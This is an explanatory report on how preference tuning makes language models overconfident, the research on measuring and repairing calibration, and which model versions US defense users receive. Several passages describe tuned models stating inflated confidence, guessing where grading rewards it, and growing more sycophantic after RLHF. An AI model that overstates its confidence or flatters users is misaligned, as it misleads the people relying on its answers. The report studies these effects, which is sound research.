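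The KL penalty only slows the sharpening. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the sharpening to the goal of maximizing average reward. Without the penalty, the best policy is always to give the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it to the alternative.

### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call "preference collapse", the tuned model almost entirely ignores a minority preference. This can happen even when the reward model reproduces human preferences perfectly, because the solution multiplies those preferences by the reference model's probabilities. At β = 1, the tuned model preserves a 55/45 split among people only if the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model gave one response 99%, the split among people hardly matters. For pairs of responses sampled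 from Llama 2 7B, the reference model's split was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The difference may come from length, since the probability of a response shrinks with every extra token.

The 2024 paper proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. That would still not make the model calibrated about facts, because the share of people who like an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct.

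In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues extend the idea to exam questions. After DPO on a pair of responses, they argue, the model favors the chosen response more strongly than people did:

P(chosen) / (P(chosen) + P(rejected)) > share of people who preferred it

The habit learned from preference pairs then carries over to new pairs and to the answer letters A, B, C and D, so the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. All four preference-tuned models tested were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. These results fit this explanation, but a general sharpening of every distribution would produce the same reliability diagram.

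### Margins that keep growing

DPO has a further problem of its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, turns the RLHF solution around. If the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward, one can recover the reward from the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Let the margin Δ be the amount by which tuning has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

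loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

This is log loss again, which is a proper scoring rule, but DPO uses it to score predictions of which response a person picked, not which response is true. If 55% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.55. With β = 0.1, Δ = 2, and the odds grow by a factor of 7.4, as in the RLHF example.

A preference dataset, however, typically records only one verdict per pair. The observed preference is then 100%, and no finite margin is large enough to match it. Huang and colleagues show this with the slope of the loss, −βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so every further pass through the data widens the margin a little more. This weakness was already known, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an earlier alternative, identity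 preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin. In a small synthetic experiment, IPO avoided the overfitting that DPO showed.

Huang and colleagues' own remedy puts a ceiling on the margin:

loss = −log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

H is the reference model's entropy on the question and V is its vocabulary size. Once βΔ reaches M, the pair no longer changes the model. M is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and would fall to 1.4 if the reference model spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. These limits correspond to predicted human preferences of 98% and 80%.

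They compared the two losses in their ten-pass stress test of Mistral 7B.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard → bounded | Accuracy, standard → bounded | ECE, standard → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% | 0.282 → 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 → 1,612 | 46.8% → 47.5% | 0.324 → 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% | 0.391 → 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% | 0.410 → 0.363 |

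The largest reduction in confident errors was 35.3%, after eight passes. After one pass, the reduction ranged from 2% to 11% across four starting models, because few margins had reached the ceiling.

The ECE column suggests that unlimited margins cause only part of the overconfidence. With the ceiling in place, accuracy did not change and the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens rose only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.77, but ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. The ceiling removed only about a third of the ECE increase that standard DPO caused.

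The theory also has a gap, because a growing Δ need not make the model more confident in its answers to other questions. Δ compares two particular responses, and it can grow without limit because the rejected one becomes ever less likely. Qwen3 8B's top-two gap did not grow uncontrollably under DPO, which shows that growth in Δ does not always carry over to other questions.

### Reward models that favor confidence

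The overconfidence could also come from the reward itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), regardless of its quality.

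When two copies of the same response differed only in the line giving a confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one. When the rejected response had the high confidence score and the chosen one the low score, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than they had without the scores. The pattern held for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and for Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model that can serve as a reward model because it was trained with DPO.

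More recent reward models have a related bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the current rankings, by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

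Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's activations that corresponds to hedging and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and to hedged answers on questions where they could not. So the models contained some usable information about their own reliability, but their bias against hedging had outweighed it.

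The bias probably starts with the people whose preferences are used in training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work that found reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements, and interpreted this as a sign that the human preference data penalizes uncertainty. In that work, plain statements also scored higher than emphatic ones such as "I'm certain that", so the bias is more against hedging than in favor of emphatic certainty.

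To test whether a biased reward model produces an overconfident language model, Leng and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3 8B with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, and asked each to state its confidence. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with no reasoning before the answer.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 72% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
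| Ordinary RLHF | 76% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| RLHF, some prompts asking for confidence | 77% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 77% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 77% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 3 8B in 9 of 12 comparisons, covering six datasets with and without reasoning, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. For Mistral 7B answering directly, it raised ECE in five of six comparisons, each time by less than 0.02.

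If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, ordinary RLHF raised Llama 3 8B's average stated confidence on all six datasets when the model answered directly, but by less than two points, from a level that was already between 87% and 99%. Accuracy often rose by more than confidence did, and in those cases ECE fell.

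The third row is much better evidence that the bias matters. Ordinary RLHF used prompts that did not include a request for confidence, so the reward model's bias toward high numbers had little opportunity to affect training. The third version used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts included that request. Stated confidence rose to about 99% or higher on all six datasets. On two of them, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 and accuracy and ECE summed to 1, which means the model's stated confidence was 100% for every answer.

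Both corrections change what the reward model pays for. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training on copies of each pair with high and low scores attached, so that it learns to favor high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence from the response, scores what remains, and adds

2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

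Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to a response's score when that score is one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 when it is one point below.

When Llama 3 8B answered directly, both methods gave it a lower ECE than ordinary RLHF on all six datasets, with broadly similar accuracy. Neither method requires labels showing which answers are correct. ECE fell mostly because the model stated lower confidence. Under PPO-C, AUROC rose on four datasets, fell on two, and stayed below 0.6 on all six, so confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The PPO-C adjustment is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence, so the best strategy is to state 100% whenever the reward is likely to be above average and 0% otherwise.

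The same correction did better on discrimination in some tests when applied to DPO. On grade-school math with reasoning, Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute some overconfidence to the way benchmarks are scored, rather than to the training algorithm. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the software-engineering test SWE-bench. Developers who compete on such benchmarks will tend to select models that guess. RLVR brings the same incentive into training, since its standard reward is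 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error. If t is 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so a test-taker's best strategy is to answer when it is more than 90% sure and abstain otherwise.

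*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried a simpler version of the idea in RLVR, with a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the view that the grading rule matters.

The argument explains why models guess, but not why they sound sure when they do. A model graded only on accuracy loses nothing by adding "I'm about 20% sure" to a guess, so something else must lead models to omit the caveat. A good candidate is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

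### Saying an answer and believing it

The main objection to much of this evidence is that a model's probability of giving an answer can differ from its confidence that the answer is right. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has an 80% chance of being right and answer B has a 20% chance. A calibrated base model, asked many times, answers A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, and is right 68% of the time. An assistant that always answers A is right 80% of the time. This serves users better, so training that rewards right answers should push the probability of A towards 100%. A reliability diagram drawn from answer probabilities would then show severe overconfidence, even if the model could still report, when asked, that A is only 80% likely to be right.

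The objection applies to much of the evidence, including the GPT-4 plots, which use the probabilities of answer letters. We would expect a model that has learned to give its best answer every time to show the rise from 60% to 92%, the collapse onto one letter and the widening gap between the top two tokens. These changes show that answer probability no longer measures the model's internal estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. That still matters to a customer who reads 92% as the chance of being right, but it is a different fault from losing the estimate itself.

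The case in which the second answer rises from 40% to 83% is harder to justify, because a model that concentrates on its best answer should not switch to one it rated less likely. Such a switch would lower accuracy, and Mistral 7B's accuracy did fall over ten passes of standard DPO. That evidence is only suggestive, because ten passes of training could damage a model's knowledge in other ways.

The objection is weakest against the reward-model experiments. An assistant that always answers A can still give its confidence as 80%, and a stated confidence is a direct report of belief. Leng and colleagues' reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence, and training on prompts that asked for confidence pushed the stated numbers to the top of the scale. Choosing the best answer cannot explain that increase, nor can it explain Fein and colleagues' results,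 because hedging a wrong answer does not change which answer the model gives.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is partly right. Guessing is the best policy under the grading rule they describe, so a guess need not reflect a false belief. But when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it often does in intelligence work, the most useful response to a question with an uncertain answer is "I don't know", and a model trained to guess will not give it.

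The two kinds of distortion also differ in how easily a user could reverse them. If tuning multiplies the odds on the model's favorite answer by 7.4 on every question, 60% becomes 92% and 80% becomes 97%. The higher probability stays higher, and dividing the odds by 7.4 recovers the original probabilities. If tuning instead raises whichever answer sounds surer, the size and direction of the change vary from question to question, so no single correction can undo it.

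## Is the lost calibration gone, or only hidden?

One view is that tuning only sharpens the output, so the model's confidence still varies between answers, and a user who knows how far tuning stretched the confidence scores can scale them back. The other view is that tuning destroys some of the information about uncertainty, so that right and wrong answers get the same confidence and no correction can separate them.

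A lower ECE after a correction doesn't show that the calibration was only hidden, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC and the Brier score after the correction are better tests. On multiple-choice questions, they support the view that calibration is only hidden fairly well. On short factual questions, tuned models' outputs seem to lose much of the information about which answers are right, though some of it survives in the models' internal activations.

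### What a temperature can undo

A language model computes a score z, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T first:

P(answer i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two answers, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose a base model gives one answer 80%, which is odds of 4, and tuning raises the odds to 4^2.5 = 32, or 97%. A temperature of 2.5 returns the odds to 4 and the probability to 80%.

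The same temperature applied to a four-option question gives these results.

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| B | 2.0% | 14.6% |
| C | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| D | 0.3% | 6.8% |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, so A is still first, D is still last, and the model's accuracy stays the same. If the model gives these same four probabilities on two questions, and A is wrong on one and right on the other, its confidence in A moves to 69% on both and still can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. With two options, temperature also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, that ranking can shift somewhat, because the flattening depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability.

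Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found early support for the first view in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In what they called a quick experiment, they tested RLHF models built from the company's own base models. The RLHF models seemed very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. Because the same value worked for all three, a user could fit the temperature on one set of questions and apply it to another. They warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't repair.

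Müller and colleagues describe what such damage could look like. Many of the instruction-tuned models they tested put nearly all their probability on a single answer letter for almost every question. They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, because recalibration cannot recover information that the scores no longer contain. Polarization was largely absent in Mistral's models and in two families of reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weighed several options before answering. It did appear in two other reasoning families, gpt-oss and Magistral, which committed to one option early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain why only some models show it, but the developers have not disclosed enough to check this.

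### Asking the model instead

Even if tuning distorts the output probabilities, a model might still give a good estimate when asked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. Most of these models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. These are the ECEs for GPT-4.

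| Questions | Agreement of ten samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

On the two harder sets, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses instead of one. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that models judged an answer better after seeing five of their own samples for the same question. The benefit also depended on the model. With a single guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than agreement on two of the three sets.

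On trivia and science questions, GPT-4's stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as agreement among repeated samples did, and on TruthfulQA it did better. Evidently, RLHF had left the model with some usable estimate of its own accuracy that repeated sampling did not show. But Tian and colleagues had no base versions of the commercial models, so they could not tell whether the estimate was as good as before tuning.

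Stated confidence looks less promising in newer open models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. Stated confidence had the higher ECE in three of four tuned models, though the difference was negligible in one of the three. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, without special training, models state only a few different confidence values, which separate errors from correct answers less well than token probabilities do.

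Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the comparison that Tian and colleagues could not. They asked their six pairs of base and tuned models for confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Each model judged all four options of every MMLU question separately, so three-quarters of the answers it judged were wrong, and a model that always gave 100% would have an ECE of 0.75.

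The tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions in all 18 combinations of model and method, with or without the chat template. For P(True), the average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.288 with the template. For percentages it rose from 0.393 to 0.608, and for phrases from 0.340 to 0.501.

This supports the second view less strongly than it appears to, because the base models were already bad at stating confidence. Assigning 25% to every option gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The base models beat that in only 5 of the 18 combinations, four of them with P(True), and the tuned models with the template beat it in one. So the percentages and phrases had little calibration to lose. The P(True) results are more troubling, because several base models had been well calibrated by that measure. Gemma 3 4B's ECE, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.65.

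### Answers shown as the model's own

Part of the problem comes from who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer as the model's own earlier reply and once with it as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases.

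With percentages, the bias was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had it, at 8 to 22 points depending on the method.

Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. A model's real samples are also hard for it to judge because they are the answers it already leans towards. That can't explain the newer result, because the answers in that experiment were identical. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can't explain it either, since it would make models surer of the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. That inference would be sensible in ordinary use, but here the researchers had planted the answers, most of them wrong. The bias may be smaller, or do less harm, when the answer really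 is the model's own.

Users can therefore repair the calibration by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct. This requires no retraining or access to the model's weights.

| Way of asking | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, own answer | ECE, tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
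| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

On average, this undid about half of the calibration loss for P(True) and five-sixths for percentages. With phrases, the tuned models were then better calibrated than the base models. The gains were usually smaller on questions without listed options. On TruthfulQA, for example, ECE fell by 0.06 to 0.08.

Some of the improvement may come from lower confidence on every answer, which reduces ECE when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. After the repair, the tuned models beat the Brier score of 0.1875 in 5 of 18 combinations, the same number as the base models. So the method returns stated confidence to roughly where it was before tuning, which was not very good. It may also replace one bias with another, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that RLHF can make models more sycophantic. So the user's message should not hint at what the user believes.

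### When the samples stop disagreeing

The evidence that tuning destroys information comes mainly from Huang and colleagues. They measured semantic entropy, which captures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The researcher groups the answers by meaning and computes

entropy = −Σ (share of group) × log(share of group)

The entropy of ten answers is zero if they are all identical and 1.03 nats if they split five, three and two. Entropy helps to find errors if a model's answers vary more when they are wrong. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned models, barely better than chance. Rescaling the scores could not restore the difference between right and wrong answers.

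Huang and colleagues also resampled questions that tuned models had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral 7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3 8B's recurred. The right answer appeared in only 7.1% of Mistral's new samples. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the recurrence rates to 44.1% for Mistral and 49.5% for Qwen, but mostly because the models gave different wrong answers.

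The recurrence is less informative than it seems, because the researchers had selected these errors for their high answer probability. If the tokens in a three-token answer have an average probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.95³ ≈ 86%, so the model should repeat it most of the time. The same kind of selection might also explain part of the fall to 0.51. In a more detailed comparison, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 for agreement among samples, but only for answers given at 95% or more. Samples will mostly agree at that level, even when the answer is wrong.

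Müller and colleagues got good results for agreement with models that reasoned before answering and on questions that were not selected by confidence. Agreement is more likely to fail on short questions about obscure people and places, where a tuned model can settle on one invented name and repeat it.

Even among answers given a probability of 95% or more, higher probabilities still tended to go with right answers. The exact probability separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, and the entropy of the model's full output distribution did slightly better. Neither is much use in practice, because discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral 7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3 8B.

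More of the signal survives inside the model. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident errors using only Mistral 7B's internal activations. Near the last layer, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes of it, which suggests that even very heavy DPO left the distinction intact inside the model. Huang and colleagues label the earlier model "base", but it was probably the instruction-tuned model from which DPO started, because the untuned Mistral 7B made only 97 confident errors in their main test. If so, the result doesn't show what instruction tuning did. However, a probe might detect how obscure a question is rather than how sure the model is, a problem that Kadavath and colleagues raise about their own trained predictors.

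Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, and the methods that don't need that access did poorly. Huang and colleagues tried five ways of reducing confident errors in Llama 3 8B without retraining, and the best removed 8.3% of those errors. Telling the model to answer "I do not know" when unsure removed 5.6%, but it also eliminated about a third of the model's correct answers.

### Using the base model as a reference

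To choose a temperature, a user normally needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to produce in a specialist field. Luo and colleagues instead run the base and tuned models on the same unlabelled questions and pick the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. They no longer need the base model once they have chosen the temperature.

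The method uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. Suppose the base model gives A 20% and B 60%, while the tuned model gives A 95%. The base model's confidence applies to its own answer, B, and is a poor guide to how often the tuned model is right when it picks A. Including such questions also pushes the temperature towards infinity, because raising it can bring the top answer of four down towards 25% but never to 20%. The tuned model then becomes underconfident.

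On MMLU, the method cut the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting a temperature with labelled answers cut it only to 0.097, probably because each subject had few labelled questions.

Luo and colleagues also applied it to the Allen Institute for AI's tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B after each training step, using medical exam questions. The results are relevant to Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier training.

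| Version | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO added a lot of overconfidence, but rescaling with a single temperature removed nearly all of the increase. The corrected Brier scores are almost identical, so if accuracy was similar too, DPO and RLVR made the probabilities more extreme without destroying much information. This is the best evidence for the first view, but it covers only multiple-choice questions. Without a Brier score for the base model, we also can't tell whether SFT had already destroyed some information.

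A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares the base and tuned models layer by layer. When the models agree on the answer, their intermediate predictions are nearly the same, and tuning has mainly inflated the final confidence. When they disagree, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer, so simple sharpening describes only the first group of questions. Using both groups, the newer method reduced the ECE of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for the earlier method. It also requires access to the base model's internal layers.

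A buyer who receives only the tuned version can't run the matching base model on its own questions, so it can't use either method in its original form. Another developer's base model may work instead. Luo and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o against three small open base models on medical exam questions, and GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The best-calibrated base model gave the best result, so the approach depends on finding an open model that is well calibrated in the buyer's field, which is harder to count on for unpublished doctrine or intelligence reporting than for medical exams.

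Both the substitute and fitting a temperature to labelled questions require GPT-4o's answer probabilities. A buyer whose supplier withholds those probabilities has to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated sampling.

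## Which versions of commercial models do defense buyers receive?

Users of the US Defense Department's main AI portal get a chat window connected to a tuned model, and the department has said little about how that model was tuned. Most ways of repairing a tuned model's calibration require something from the supplier, such as the answer probabilities, the weights or the matching base model, and the portal's users get none of these.

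### The models on GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by executive order, though not by Congress) opened its portal, GenAI.mil, on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. In April 2026 it added two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government followed on August 31. By then 1.7 million of the department's 3 million or more staff had used the portal, according to the department. All three products may handle sensitive but not classified information.

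Public information about which models these products run is incomplete. The department's release on ChatGPT Mil gives no version number. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* quotes an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's work as saying that ChatGPT Mil was running GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon move to GPT-5.6 Terra. If that is right, military users started one version behind OpenAI's newest model at the time.

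Descriptions of these products often use the word "custom", which mostly seems to refer to security. OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT running in government cloud infrastructure, with safeguards "at the model and platform level", in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that the department's data can't go into a commercial model, so engineers built ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment. A former official described the preparation as finding computing resources, tracking users' permissions, compiling the data the model will use and passing security tests by two agencies. Nobody in these accounts mentions training on military text.

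None of this shows whether the weights differ from those of the public model. A safeguard at the model level could mean extra preference tuning, which might change calibration, or only different instructions placed before the user's message. Instructions can also affect calibration, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer strongly affects the model's confidence in it. Journalists sometimes call the products "military-tuned", but that doesn't establish that anyone fine-tuned them.

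OpenAI also says it won't use data from GenAI.mil to train its "public or commercial models". Taken literally, that wording would still allow it to train a model only for the government. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a broader commitment to keep the data inside its environment and not train on it.

The August releases contain no figures on accuracy or calibration. When the portal opened, the Department of War said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Searching may well make more answers correct, but the model can still be overconfident about the ones it gets wrong. Grok for Government has automatic, fast and expert reasoning modes. Reasoning before an answer can improve or worsen calibration, so a result measured in one mode might not hold in another.

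The Marine Corps leaves it to users to catch incorrect responses. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide based on Marine Corps orders, warns of "confident-sounding but incorrect responses" and tells Marines to verify every fact, citation and figure independently. The advice is sound, but nobody can check every output at this scale, and the guide offers no way to decide which to check first.

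More information may not be coming soon. In November 2026 the department renamed the office that helps run the portal from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. Experts then urged the new office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

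### Classified networks

Much less is known about the models on classified networks, where most intelligence work takes place. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that the companies' technology will help combine data, understand situations and make decisions, but it does not name any models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department planned to use the new tools.

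Anthropic is missing from the list because of a contract dispute. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move covered Maven, the department's main platform for operational data, which uses Palantir's software.

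Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either. Neither remark is about reliability. Preference tuning trains models to give answers that people like, so a model's popularity is poor evidence that its confidence can be trusted. After a switch, users also can't rely on what they had learned about when to believe the old model. A confidence threshold that caught most of Claude's errors might catch far fewer of ChatGPT's, and nothing published indicates that anyone has tested for this.

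### A chat window without an API

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send questions to a model and collect the answers automatically. In the same September report, an unnamed US official said there was "no API access to GenAI.mil". The Marine Corps guide lists API access as a planned feature, with no date. No announcement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

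The official also complained of being unable to build agents. But the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool in the Gemini part of the portal that lets staff build assistants for multi-step tasks without writing code, so the complaint was probably about agents that connect to other software, such as the official's own inbox.

Measuring calibration is laborious without an API. Asking a model 500 test questions ten times each takes 5,000 exchanges, which an analyst would have to type or paste by hand instead of leaving software to run them. Users can still ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, and they can still use the repair of copying its answer into a new user message. A small office could try both on a hundred questions with known answers.

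An API would make repeated sampling practical, but it would provide answer probabilities only if the supplier chose to return them. Some US government users do have API access. USAi's *API Documentation* describes a government service through which agencies' software can query commercial Gemini and Claude models.

### Closed models, open models and missing base versions

How much a buyer can find out depends on what the developer has released.

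| Release | Examples | What the buyer can measure or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, tuned version only | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude | Stated confidence and agreement between samples; answer probabilities if the supplier returns them |
| Open weights, base and tuned versions | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 | All readings of confidence, internal activations, and the change from base to tuned |
| Open weights, tuned version only | gpt-oss | All readings of confidence and internal activations, but no comparison with the base model |

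A buyer of a closed model can measure how well calibrated it is, but not how much calibration it lost during tuning. Its current calibration matters more for day-to-day use, but the loss matters if the buyer wants to know whether a better-calibrated version exists or wants to use the base model to correct the tuned one.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights for anyone to download. If the developer also releases the base version, a buyer can compare it with the tuned version on its own questions, as researchers have done with exam questions and trivia. The buyer can also choose which version to train further. Companies have already built military models on open weights, including Scale AI's Defense Llama. Armies outside the United States can use the same releases. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army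 had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. France's armed forces ministry instead has a framework agreement, announced in January 2026, for access to models from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral has published base versions of some of its models, but that doesn't show which versions the ministry receives.

Open-weight releases don't always include a base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both already instruction-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning. A buyer can read every answer probability and fit a temperature to labelled questions, but can't run the base model to see what tuning changed. The lack of a base model matters here because gpt-oss is one of the families in which Müller and colleagues found polarization, which rescaling can't repair.

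In August 2025, Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, tried to turn gpt-oss-20b, a tuned model, back into a base model. He trained a small add-on that makes it continue ordinary text again, as a base model does. But the result is not a safe reference for calibration, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare its probabilities with those of the original base model.

NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the suppliers for classified networks, work on open-weight models, and NVIDIA has published base versions of some of its own. The department may therefore have access to base models that its announcements don't mention. Most of its staff would still use closed, tuned models.

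### The dispute over refusals

A contract could also affect how a supplier tunes a model. Documents released to The Intercept under the Freedom of Information Act show that the department asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the phrase appears in an expanded version of a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million.

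OpenAI says it never agreed to this clause. Its spokesperson said that the document was an earlier draft from the department, that the department removed the language after OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause.

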